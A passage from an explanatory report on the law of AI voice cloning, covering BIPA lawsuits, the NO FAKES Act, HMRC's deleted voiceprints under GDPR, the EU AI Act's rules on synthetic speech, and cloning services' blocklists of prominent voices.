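Judges have dismissed BIPA claims that were vague about the technology. In April 2026 a Chicago judge dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service used at Northwestern University because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that it collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). Oetken had rejected Lehrman's claim about AI training for a similar reason. The lawyers in the ElevenLabs case wrote ten paragraphs on how training works, which may be enough to avoid dismissal at the first stage even if "necessarily" turns out to be wrong.

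Google and Meta asked the judges in late July to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). At the end of November, Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026) reported that a judge had refused to dismiss a class action by musicians against Suno, a company that generates songs with AI. The singer Jason Isbell is among those suing over the use of their voiceprints and likenesses, and The Chicks and 15 other artists have joined. The ruling shows that a claim of this general kind can survive a motion to dismiss, but it is a less certain guide to the nine suits because the Suno case also concerns singers' likenesses and the musicians can point to a product that makes music like theirs.

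### Destroying or retraining the models

Besides money, the plaintiffs suing ElevenLabs want the court to make the company name the sources of all its voice training data, down to individual recordings and web addresses. They also want the company to destroy their voiceprints, including copies in caches and saved versions of models. Finally, they want it to destroy its main speech models or retrain them without the disputed data, and to recall copies from business partners.

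The logic is that ElevenLabs cannot simply delete a voice from a finished model as it could delete a file. In its terms of service, the company also claims permanent rights over models made from users' voice data, even after it deletes the original recordings. If a court found that the company had trained its models unlawfully but let it keep them, the damages would in effect be a fee for ignoring the law, possibly a small one for a company of that size.

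Retraining would be expensive and would do little to protect the plaintiffs from cloning. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of people would probably work just as well without these seven, and its users could still copy Marin's voice from a short clip of an old broadcast. A retraining order would, however, give the plaintiffs control over whether their work helps to build a competing product. It would also put them in a strong bargaining position, since a company facing such an order has good reason to pay for consent.

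Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that the suit accuses Nvidia of commercially distributing models trained on the plaintiffs' voices. A developer can recall a model only while it knows who has it. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can stop offering the file but cannot retrieve the copies.

An index built for voice matching would be easier to bring under BIPA because its embeddings exist to identify people, which makes them voiceprints even by Google's definition. It would also be easier to correct, since the operator can delete one person's entries without affecting anyone else's. The act makes no exception for public figures or for recordings already online. As written, it would require a company running such an index to get a written release from each Illinois politician, broadcaster and narrator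 in it before computing their embeddings.

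## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed right over digital replicas

American law protects voices piecemeal. The Illinois law on voiceprints applies when a company measures a voice, and the New York law applies when somebody uses a voice in trade, so neither fits a case like the fake Biden call. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), a bill in Congress, would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or appearance.

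*Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Manatt, counts the 2026 bill as the proposal's fourth appearance in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, and IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) describes the vote as unanimous. It was a voice vote, which doesn't record individual positions, and four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

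One of the four, Ted Cruz, stopped the bill on 30 September. Marsha Blackburn, its leading Republican supporter, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but objected that it wasn't ready, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). As of December 2026 the bill had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

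### Whose voice, and what counts as a copy

The committee rewrote several clauses before sending the bill to the full Senate. The resulting text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as new, computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or likeness. The replica must also appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which that person did not perform, or in one that materially alters the character of a real performance. Remixes and remasters that the copyright holder has authorised do not count.

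The bill doesn't specify who has to find the voice identifiable or set a minimum similarity score. Its definition of a digital replica doesn't cover human impressionists, so Bette Midler could not have used this law against the singer in Ford's commercial. But the definition doesn't depend on whose recordings the software learned from, so David Greene, the former radio host suing Google, would not have to prove that Google had trained on his broadcasts.

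He would have to prove that Google knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that its artificial host was an unauthorised replica of him. The committee also added a defence for "purely coincidental" resemblance, which protects a company only if the person has no public recognition or the voice has no commercial value. A well-known broadcaster could therefore win a case over a coincidental resemblance when an unknown person would lose.

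The right belongs to every human being, living or dead. People cannot sell it during their lifetime or lose it in bankruptcy, but they can license it. A licence lasts ten years at most, and the person has to sign a written agreement with "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Lovo's messages asking Paul Lehrman for recordings for "research purposes" would hardly have met that standard for selling a clone of his voice.

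Licences for children last no more than five years, end when the child turns 18 and need a court's approval. Union contracts that deal with digital replicas are exempt from these licence rules. Anyone using a recording made under a licence can keep using it on the same terms after the licence expires. For example, a narrator could not withdraw an old audiobook, but the publisher would need a new licence to make another.

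After someone's death, the heirs or other holders keep the right for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use of the voice in the two years before each expiry. This is easy for performers' estates because the committee counts the commercial availability of one recognisable recording as use. A singer's estate could renew 12 times and keep the right for the full 70 years, while a town councillor's family would probably lose it after ten.

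The heirs of people who died ten or more years before the law passed could also claim the right, if they registered soon after it took effect and the voice was still in use. The Copyright Office would keep a public directory of the rights registered for people who have died. It would contain names and contact details but no recordings, so it could not be used to match voices.

### Who would have to pay

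The bill would impose liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also impose liability for offering a product or service that is designed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

The bill's list of prohibited acts does not include making a replica. Paul Carpenter, the magician who cloned Biden's voice and emailed the result to Steve Kramer, would probably not have been liable, whereas Kramer, who sent it to thousands of phones, would have been. The bill's focus on making replicas available to the public also weakens one of the arguments for it. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn argues that AI should not give scammers a free pass to exploit a person's voice. But a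 scammer who plays a cloned voice to one parent over the phone may not be making it available to the public.

The bill would largely shield general cloning services from liability. A company that sold a "Taylor Swift voice" without her permission would be liable, but one whose software copies any clip a customer uploads would not, unless it advertised the software for copying particular people without permission. A general service would also not be liable for what its customers published.

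The amounts depend on who publishes the replica:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages for each work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

The imitated person can instead claim actual losses plus the publisher's profits, if the total is higher. Courts can add punitive damages for wilful violations, and a losing defendant pays the other side's legal fees. A platform in the last row would reach the limit after 150 displays, which a popular video gets in minutes.

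Kramer, by contrast, would have owed Biden $5,000 in fixed damages, because all 9,581 calls played the same work. Only punitive damages could have brought the total close to the $6 million the FCC fined him for the false phone number.

Victims would have three years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the replica. New York allows only one year from first publication.

### A cloned song and the notice procedure

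Suppose that a singer finds a song on a video platform in a cloned version of her voice. She never recorded it, and an anonymous user uploaded it. Under the bill, events would go like this:

1. The singer sends a signed notice to the agent whom the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. She identifies herself and the song, explains where to find it, and declares in good faith that she did not authorise it and that no exception applies.
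2. The platform removes the song "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours or days.
3. From then on, the platform also removes new uploads that match the song's "digital fingerprint".
4. The platform tells the singer and the uploader what it has done.
5. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake. The platform may then restore the song, but not for at least 14 days, and it has to take the song down again if the singer sues.

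The singer's record label could also send the notice or bring the lawsuit if it has an exclusive contract with her. She could ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue it without a judge first deciding whether the song broke the law.

The third step applies only to copies uploaded after the platform processes the notice. If ten other users had already posted the song, the singer would have to find each copy and report it. The duty to keep copies out covers sites that mainly host users' uploads and music services that carry a lot of them. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies that join the scheme have to act on the material or links named in a notice, but don't have to look for copies.

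### Matching the recording, not the voice

The third step depends on the bill's definition of a digital fingerprint, which is an identifier made by "a cryptographic hash function (or similar function)" or by another tool that the platform chooses. The identifier must be unique to a specific piece of material, so that it is "effectively certain" not to match a different piece.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one, so an uploader could avoid a match by saving the song in another format. A platform could instead use an audio fingerprint, which describes the pattern of sound and usually survives compression, but this would identify the recording rather than the singer.

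A speaker embedding could not serve as a fingerprint under this definition, because different recordings of one person give similar embeddings. A second song in the same cloned voice would be different material, and the platform would not have to remove it until the singer sent another notice. The bill also states that, apart from the steps above, platforms need not monitor their services or look for replicas. It therefore requires matching the file, or at most the recording, and does not require anyone to keep an index of voices.

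The bill may encourage people to build voice-matching tools. A singer with 200 fakes online would have to send 200 notices, and searching for her voice is the obvious way to find them all. The bill makes such searches safer for platforms because voluntarily using a removal tool does not by itself prove that they knew of a violation.

But searching for one singer means measuring the voice in every upload, including the voices of people with no connection to her. Illinois's biometric law could require their written consent for this. Any large voice search also makes mistakes. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, comparing a million uploads with 1,000 protected singers each month would produce about 100,000 false matches a month.

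### "Another layer of internet censorship"

The bill exempts several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentaries and biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if "consistent with the public interest"
- uses that are fleeting or negligible
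- advertisements for any of these works

The exemptions do not cover sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorised is no defence, so an accurately captioned fake song would still be unlawful unless an exemption applied. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions have separate protection.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants Congress to reject the bill. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" to the copyright takedown system and platforms' own removal rules. Trendacosta argues that parody, news and criticism would suffer because platforms would remove whatever somebody complained about.

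Some of the EFF's claims do not match the bill's text. The EFF describes a property right in a person's look, voice and "general style", but the bill covers only voice and visual likeness. The EFF also predicts that platforms would have to filter for "anything that might be a digital replica", which the bill's definition of a fingerprint and its clause on monitoring both contradict.

The objection about incentives is stronger. Under the bill, a platform that removes a lawful parody after a complaint owes its creator nothing, while one that leaves up an unlawful replica owes at least $25,000. The bill reduces the penalty to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. But a parody in a cloned voice is a replica, so this clause doesn't protect a platform that wrongly concludes that a song is parody. EFF makes this point in an account of a joint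 letter with nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, and puts the penalty for a wrong guess at up to $750,000. That maximum applies to platforms that have not tried in good faith to follow the rules. For the rest, the fixed sum is $25,000.

Filing a counter-notice is also harder than filing a notice. The singer can sign her notice electronically, while the uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary, make a statement under penalty of perjury, provide contact details and agree that a federal court can hear a case against them. A satirist who posts anonymously would probably not contest the removal.

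The EFF's complaint that the penalties for bad-faith notices are too weak is only partly fair. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider the exemptions in good faith would be treated as knowing the notice was false. But the uploader would have to sue to collect.

The groups also warn that people could sign away their voices, for example by accepting a platform's terms of service. The ban on selling the right, the ten-year limit and the requirement for a specific description make this harder, but a film studio could still ask every extra to sign a ten-year exclusive licence and renew it later.

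The bill also faces opposition from the right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a sweeping licensing regime and notes that some politicians praise it for suppressing misinformation that embarrasses them. Cruz asked whether it would cover the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*. *The Onion* easily fits the satire exemption, but Trump's videos are harder to classify because courts would have wide discretion in interpreting "genuine" and "consistent with the public interest."

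Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Chris Coons, the Democratic senator who introduced it, said Congress had already held hearings and revised the text. In *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, the RIAA, the record industry's association, points to the bill's exemptions and counter-notice and adds that platforms can avoid liability by removing fakes promptly. This incentive appeals to the industry but worries the EFF.

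The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for the bill. Roll Call reports that TikTok and YouTube also support it, which suggests that large platforms expect to be able to comply.

Smaller platforms may find compliance harder. *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates that a start-up with 10 million files and a million new uploads a month would spend $1.64 million in the first year: $500,000 to fingerprint its existing files, $600,000 to fingerprint new ones and $540,000 to process notices.

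The estimate is for the 2025 bill, which had no counter-notice, and it looks high for the current one. Copies uploaded before a notice don't have to be matched, so the start-up wouldn't need to fingerprint its whole back catalogue. The price of five cents a file is also based on using an outside supplier, whereas computing a cryptographic hash costs almost nothing. The figure for notices is based on an assumption that one upload in 200 would draw a complaint.

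### State law and the alternatives

The bill would leave much existing state law in place, although Blackburn called it part of "one set of rules for AI". It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, but not claims under state law that existed on 2 January 2025. The bill would also preserve state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever they were passed.

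New York's law would therefore probably survive, as would the rule on digital replicas that Illinois brought in on 1 January 2025. The bill would not affect the Illinois biometric law. The bill's text supports the complaint by NetChoice, a technology industry group, that the sponsors promised a uniform national standard and have not delivered one.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which would remain in force under the federal bill, was a model for it. The Tennessee law protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it, and lets record labels enforce their artists' rights. It covers publishing an unauthorised imitation and distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce one. It does not include the federal bill's procedure for notices and fingerprints.

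In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a similar approach through copyright law. The proposal would bar people from publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last until 50 years after death, with an exemption for satire and parody. Britain has no general right in a person's voice, so performers there usually have to rely on passing off, which requires proof that the public was misled about an endorsement or the source of a product. The British government has consulted on whether people need more control over digital replicas.

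| Measure | Making a replica | Sharing it | Selling it, or a tool to make it | Collecting voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | No | Yes | Yes, but only tools aimed at particular people | No |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | No | Yes | Yes, including tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | No |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | No | Yes | Replicas yes, tools no | No |
| British consultation | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |
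| Voice trademarks | No | Only in trade | Yes, if buyers may be confused | No |

Public figures can seek some protection without waiting for legislation. In April 2026, Taylor Swift filed trademark applications to protect her voice. A registration could help her against an advertiser who uses a clone of her voice to sell perfume, but it would help much less against a fan who posts a fake song for free. It would also protect only a particular sound, so if a clone spoke other words, Swift would have to prove that buyers were likely to be confused.

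Judge Oetken's ruling in the Lovo case suggests that working narrators would get little from this route. Applying also reduces their privacy slightly, because US applicants for a sound mark must submit a recording of it, which goes into a public database under the owner's name.

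## Five million British voiceprints deleted, and the European rules

European data protection law applies as soon as somebody measures a voice to recognise it, whereas the NO FAKES Act would not stop a company from collecting and measuring voices. In 2019 a regulator used the European law to make the British tax authority delete about five million voiceprints.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) introduced a voice login, Voice ID, in January 2017. Callers to some of its helplines repeated a set phrase, which served as their password. About seven million people had enrolled by October 2018. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain. On 9 May 2019 the ICO gave HMRC 28 days to delete every voiceprint it held without explicit consent, as the law firm DWF explained in *The ICO takes Enforcement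 Action against HMRC* (2019).

The order also required HMRC's suppliers to delete their copies. Nuance, whose software the Australian benefits service used, appears to have been one of those suppliers, according to Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state-held database*.

### Why the callers' consent did not count

The ICO was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain kept a version of after leaving the EU. The GDPR forbids organisations from using biometric data to identify people unless one of a short list of grounds applies. The ICO concluded that explicit consent was the only ground HMRC could have relied on.

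In *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019), Steve Wood, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, explained what HMRC had got wrong:

- It did not tell callers that they could decline.
- It gave people who didn't want to enrol no clear option.
- It did not explain that declining would do them no harm.
- It had not properly assessed the risks of handling biometric data before the launch.

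Callers had taken an action by repeating the phrase, but following a recorded instruction doesn't show that they knew HMRC would keep a voiceprint or that they could refuse. Wood also pointed to the imbalance of power between HMRC and its customers, who can't take their tax questions to another authority.

The ICO later reasoned in the same way about Serco, whose staff could face disciplinary action for refusing to use its biometric system. Even if Serco had told them they could object, they might not have felt able to, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*. A famous actor could probably refuse to join a voice index more easily than a taxpayer could refuse HMRC, but an unknown actor might find it harder to refuse a studio.

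### What HMRC could keep

HMRC published a privacy notice in July 2018 and changed the recorded message that October, according to *HMRC's worrying GDPR breach*, an article by ICAS, a professional body for accountants. It also tried to contact the people who had already enrolled. About 1.25 million replied, and roughly 250,000 of them refused consent. HMRC deleted some of these people's records but kept others. It also kept the records of everyone who had not replied, but the ICO did not accept silence as consent.

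Six days before the date of the ICO's notice, HMRC's chief executive, Jonathan Thompson, wrote to the department's data protection officer. In the letter, *HMRC's Voice ID system and GDPR* (2019), he said HMRC had started to delete the records of around five million people who had enrolled before October 2018 and had not used the service since. HMRC would keep about 1.5 million voiceprints of customers who had used Voice ID after the message changed and had given explicit consent.

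HMRC could also keep Voice ID, which Thompson described as popular, faster and more secure. Journalists have since got past several voice logins with cloned speech, which weakens the claim about security. The ICO objected to how HMRC had enrolled people, not to voice logins in general, and it imposed no fine. If HMRC had disobeyed the order, the ICO could have sought a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

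### When a recording becomes biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that comes from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and makes it possible to identify that person uniquely or confirm who they are. Birketts, another law firm, quotes the definition in its account of the HMRC case. A recording of a named minister is therefore personal data but not yet biometric data, while an embedding that a matching system computes from the recording is biometric data.

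The stricter rule, in Article 9, covers biometric data only when an organisation processes it in order to identify somebody uniquely. In the Illinois suit against Meta, by contrast, Judge Illston asked only whether the company could identify the speaker. A company that computes embeddings just to train a speech synthesiser can argue that Article 9 does not apply because it has no interest in who is speaking. A company that builds an index to recognise people cannot make that argument. The synthesiser company would still need an ordinary legal basis, because the recordings are personal data.

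The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) objected to the word "unique" in 2021. It told European regulators that every method of identifying a speaker gives only a probability, and that it saw no prospect of one that would identify people uniquely. Read literally, the definition would then cover no voiceprints and probably few face templates.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats logging in by voice as biometric processing, according to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) explains that the draft guidelines also recommended offering users an equivalent service that does not need a voiceprint, and keeping voiceprints on the user's own device. An index of public figures' voices could not follow the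 second recommendation, because its purpose is to hold many people's voiceprints in one place.

### Does an interview make the voiceprint public too?

Article 9 makes no general exception for famous people. An operator who wants to index a minister's voice can ask for explicit consent or use another ground listed in the article. Some of those grounds, such as archiving in the public interest, depend on national law. The archiving ground might help an archivist looking for recordings of living actors. The GDPR mostly does not protect dead people's data. It also requires countries to make exemptions for journalism where they are needed for free expression, so a newsroom that checks one leaked recording is probably in a better position than a company that sells searches.

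The ground that seems to fit public figures best covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A minister who gives a television interview has plainly made the sound of her voice public, but it is less clear that she has made public the embedding that software can compute from it.

The argument for including the embedding is that it adds no fact about her. It is calculated from sounds she chose to broadcast, and anyone who recognises her on the radio does a rough version of the calculation by ear. Article 9 does not exclude biometric data from the exception, but the exception would almost never apply to it if people had to release the embeddings themselves, because nobody does.

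The argument against applying the exception starts with the wording of the law. The exception covers data that the person made public, and the law defines biometric data by the processing that produces it. The minister supplied the sound, but the operator did the processing. Unlike the broadcast, the embedding also lets software pick her out of recordings she never published, such as a private phone call or an anonymous contribution to a phone-in programme. A listener who knows her voice might recognise her once or twice, but software can do it across millions of hours of audio.

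The second argument is stronger, and the EDPB has taken the same view of faces. In its guidelines on police facial recognition, it concluded that people who make a photograph public do not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The EU's Court of Justice also reads the exception narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it asked whether people had clearly and deliberately meant to make the data available to everyone. People who give interviews mean to be heard, but few would have thought about embeddings. However, the EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could treat a voice differently from a face.

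The exception also applies only to what people publish themselves. A podcaster who uploads her own programme meets that condition, but a guest whose interview a fan has copied to YouTube may not, and neither may a junior official whose committee hearing the parliament put online. VoxCeleb used whatever videos a search returned, so it could not have relied on the exception for every clip, even if the exception did cover embeddings.

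### The decisions against Clearview AI

Regulators have already dealt with an index of this kind for faces. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social networks, computed a template from each face, and sold searches to police forces. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, three EU regulators fined the company:

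| Regulator | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30 million |

The Italian regulator also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data about people in Italy and to erase what it had. The regulators found that the company had no lawful basis for collecting the data, had breached Article 9, and had not respected people's rights to see their data and have it erased. Britain's ICO also fined Clearview, and the two have since argued in tribunals over whether British law applies to a foreign company that sells to foreign police forces.

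If publishing a photograph also counted as publishing the template, Clearview would have had a good defence under Article 9 for many of its pictures. The decisions therefore support the narrow reading of the exception. They don't settle the question for a public figure's own broadcasts, because Clearview collected photographs of the general public, including many posted by someone other than the person pictured. A regulator assessing an index of 5,000 politicians and broadcasters would find fewer people at risk and a stronger public interest in hearing them.

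The fines also show how hard it is to enforce the law against a company abroad. The Dutch regulator was still imposing penalties over the same kind of index more than two years after the Italian ban. HMRC, by contrast, started deleting its records before the ICO formally issued its order.

### Other duties for an index of named people

An operator with a ground under Article 9 also needs an ordinary legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover legitimate interest, the basis private companies use most. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. The guidelines are a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. They are about training generative models, so they are directly relevant to cloning companies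 but only indirectly relevant to matching indexes.

The EDPB accepts that detecting fraudulent content can be a legitimate interest, which would help someone who builds a voice index to expose fake recordings of politicians. It is harder to show that a large index is necessary, because a suspicious clip of one politician can be checked without one. When weighing the interest against people's rights, the EDPB counts deepfake speech among the harms that scraping can cause.

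It also writes that putting personal data on an open web page is not consent to scraping, and that the lack of a robots.txt file, the usual way to ask automated programs to stay away, is not consent either.

An operator must normally tell people that it holds their data. In one EDPB example, a developer who gathers 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website instead, because contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In another, a developer who collects recent posts from 5,000 members of a closed group, with names and email addresses, must tell each of them. An index of public figures resembles the second case, since it lists named people who can often be reached through an agent or press office.

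The draft is more lenient about sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident. *Caught in the web*, by Slaughter and May, calls this practically unavoidable at scale. The EDPB suggests that a company may be able to rely on a judgment about search engines if it takes measures to keep such data out. That could help the developer of a speech synthesiser, but not the operator of a voice index, who computes the biometric data on purpose.

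### The AI Act bans face databases but not voice databases

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also bans selling or using AI systems that, like Clearview's, build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras.

In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission wrote that the ban does not apply to the untargeted scraping of other biometric data, "such as voice samples". The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still read the guidelines that way in 2026.

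The Commission's reasons for the ban apply to voices too. It wrote that scraping faces adds to a feeling of mass surveillance and denies people the right to remain anonymous. Someone who phones a radio programme without giving a name loses the same anonymity if a company has scraped the voices of everyone on YouTube. The lawmakers considered voices elsewhere in the act. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists call centres that use voice recognition to track their employees' emotions among the practices the act forbids.

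Even a ban that included voices would probably have missed an index of public figures. The Commission treats scraping as targeted, and so outside the ban, when the tool collects data only on specific people or a group defined in advance. Oxford's list of celebrities would count as such a group. The Commission adds that a company can't get round the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody. The ban may also apply to a collector who uses faces to label voices and keeps the faces in searchable form.

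A gap in the AI Act does not make scraping voices lawful. The Commission wrote that the GDPR provides no legal basis for building a face database by untargeted scraping. Much the same reasoning would apply to a voice database, because the GDPR's definition of biometric data is not limited to particular parts of the body.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the act and postponed several of its dates. The position in December 2026 is:

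| Rule in the AI Act | Does it cover voices? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping | No | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Yes | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for other systems that identify people remotely | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Marking of synthetic audio by the provider | Yes | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
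| Labelling of deepfakes by the user | Yes | In force since 2 August 2026 |

### Identifying people at a distance

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually by comparing them with a database. The act's recitals name voice among the features that such a system might use. The police may not do this live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, they can't use it to identify a shoplifter or to scan a festival crowd for possible criminals. In 2021 the EDPB had called for a general ban on automated recognition in public spaces, including recognition of voices, but it later settled for calling remote identification "highly undesirable", as Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines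 on facial recognition in policing* reports.

This ban would rarely affect an index of public figures, because it covers physical places, not recordings. The duties for high-risk systems matter more. They will cover software that searches an index for the owner of an unknown voice, but not a bank's one-to-one voice login. A newsroom comparing a leaked clip with a single minister's voice falls between these two cases, and the act doesn't clearly say which rules apply.

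The most useful of these duties requires two trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This would catch careless errors, but fewer of the mistakes that a large index tends to produce, because a convincing soundalike may fool both listeners.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them by 16 months because the technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Older systems are exempt unless the developer significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

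### Marks and labels on synthetic speech

The act divides responsibility for synthetic speech between the company that provides the software and the person who uses it. The provider must mark the output in a form that other software can read, for example with a watermark, and offer listeners a way to detect the mark. The provider must do both, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2026). The rule applies even to narrow tools, which could include a program that only clones voices, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

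Professional users must also tell people that a deepfake is artificial. Listeners must be able to perceive the label without special tools, so an inaudible watermark is not enough. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a podcast that clones its regular presenters to discuss the news. A cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook is not a deepfake if nobody is misled about who is narrating. A radio broadcast that engineers have cleaned up without changing the words is not a deepfake either. Obvious satire and fiction need only a lighter label that doesn't spoil the work.

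The labelling rule applies whether or not the user meant to deceive anyone. A realistic voice that matches nobody could also need a label, because the Commission includes people who could plausibly exist. A regulator would therefore not have to decide whose voice it is, which is what David Greene and Google are disputing about a podcast host.

These rules would have required a political consultant like Steve Kramer to label his fake Biden call, but someone who sends a fake message from a false number is unlikely to add a label. The provider's mark would have been more useful if it survived the phone line. The act requires robust marking only as far as is technically feasible, and ElevenLabs's own classifier failed on the raw recording of that call. Free cloning programs are a bigger gap, because the Commission allows a provider to add the mark after the software has generated the speech,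 and anyone who runs a downloaded copy could leave out that step.

These marking and labelling rules apply whether or not the imitated person agreed. An accurately labelled clone of a broadcaster can satisfy the AI Act and still break German law on the right to one's own voice. The July 2026 amendment added one ban that depends on consent. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell systems designed to produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers general tools that can easily produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

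## Lists of voices that cloning services refuse to copy

The European rules require marks and labels on a clone after somebody has made it. A cloning company can act earlier by refusing to copy certain voices. It keeps a blocklist, an index of prominent people's voices, and compares every uploaded sample with each one. If the similarity score for any listed voice reaches the threshold, the service refuses to make the clone.

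Checking a voice against the list is a one-to-many search, and a false match means refusing an honest customer who sounds like somebody famous. With one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a service with a list of 500 people would turn away about 5% of customers.

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested a blocklist that contained one audiobook narrator but also blocked other people. If a sample scored above 0.86, their encoder's default threshold, against any of the narrator's recordings, the program substituted another voice. Without the filter, clones of people who were not on the list scored 0.87 on average against their samples. With it they scored 0.63, the same as the narrator's clones, so the filter must have replaced nearly everybody's voice. When the team gave the program the speakers' true identities, the other people's clones stayed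 at 0.87. A stricter threshold or a better encoder would probably have prevented much of the damage, but a company has to test for the problem.

### ElevenLabs's "no-go voices"

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) introduced Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a 15-second sample, and explained why the company was not releasing it widely. OpenAI wanted any broad release of such technology to come with a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed, and with a "no-go voice list" that blocked voices "too similar to prominent figures". Under that wording, someone who sounds like a prominent figure could be refused a clone of their own voice.

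ElevenLabs introduced its list in February 2024, after the fake Biden call, and began with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, according to GZERO Media's *Hello yes this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. The company's help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, now covers "prominent public figures"; an earlier version covered "political figures". The company says in *An update on our preparation for elections* that it blocks hundreds of voices, including those of candidates, elected officials and celebrities, and that it monitors users who try to generate a blocked voice and takes action against them.

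ElevenLabs decides who is on the list. Its help page does not name anyone on the list or offer a way to ask to be added or removed. To explain why the list is not longer, the company writes that it is evaluating more voices and wants to work with industry partners.

The best independent test is *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. It tested whether six popular tools would produce five false statements in the voices of eight politicians, using one public video of each. The tools produced a convincing fake in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs was the only company that blocked politicians' voices outright. It stopped all 25 attempts with Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, but 14 of 15 attempts worked with Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, who were apparently not on its list.

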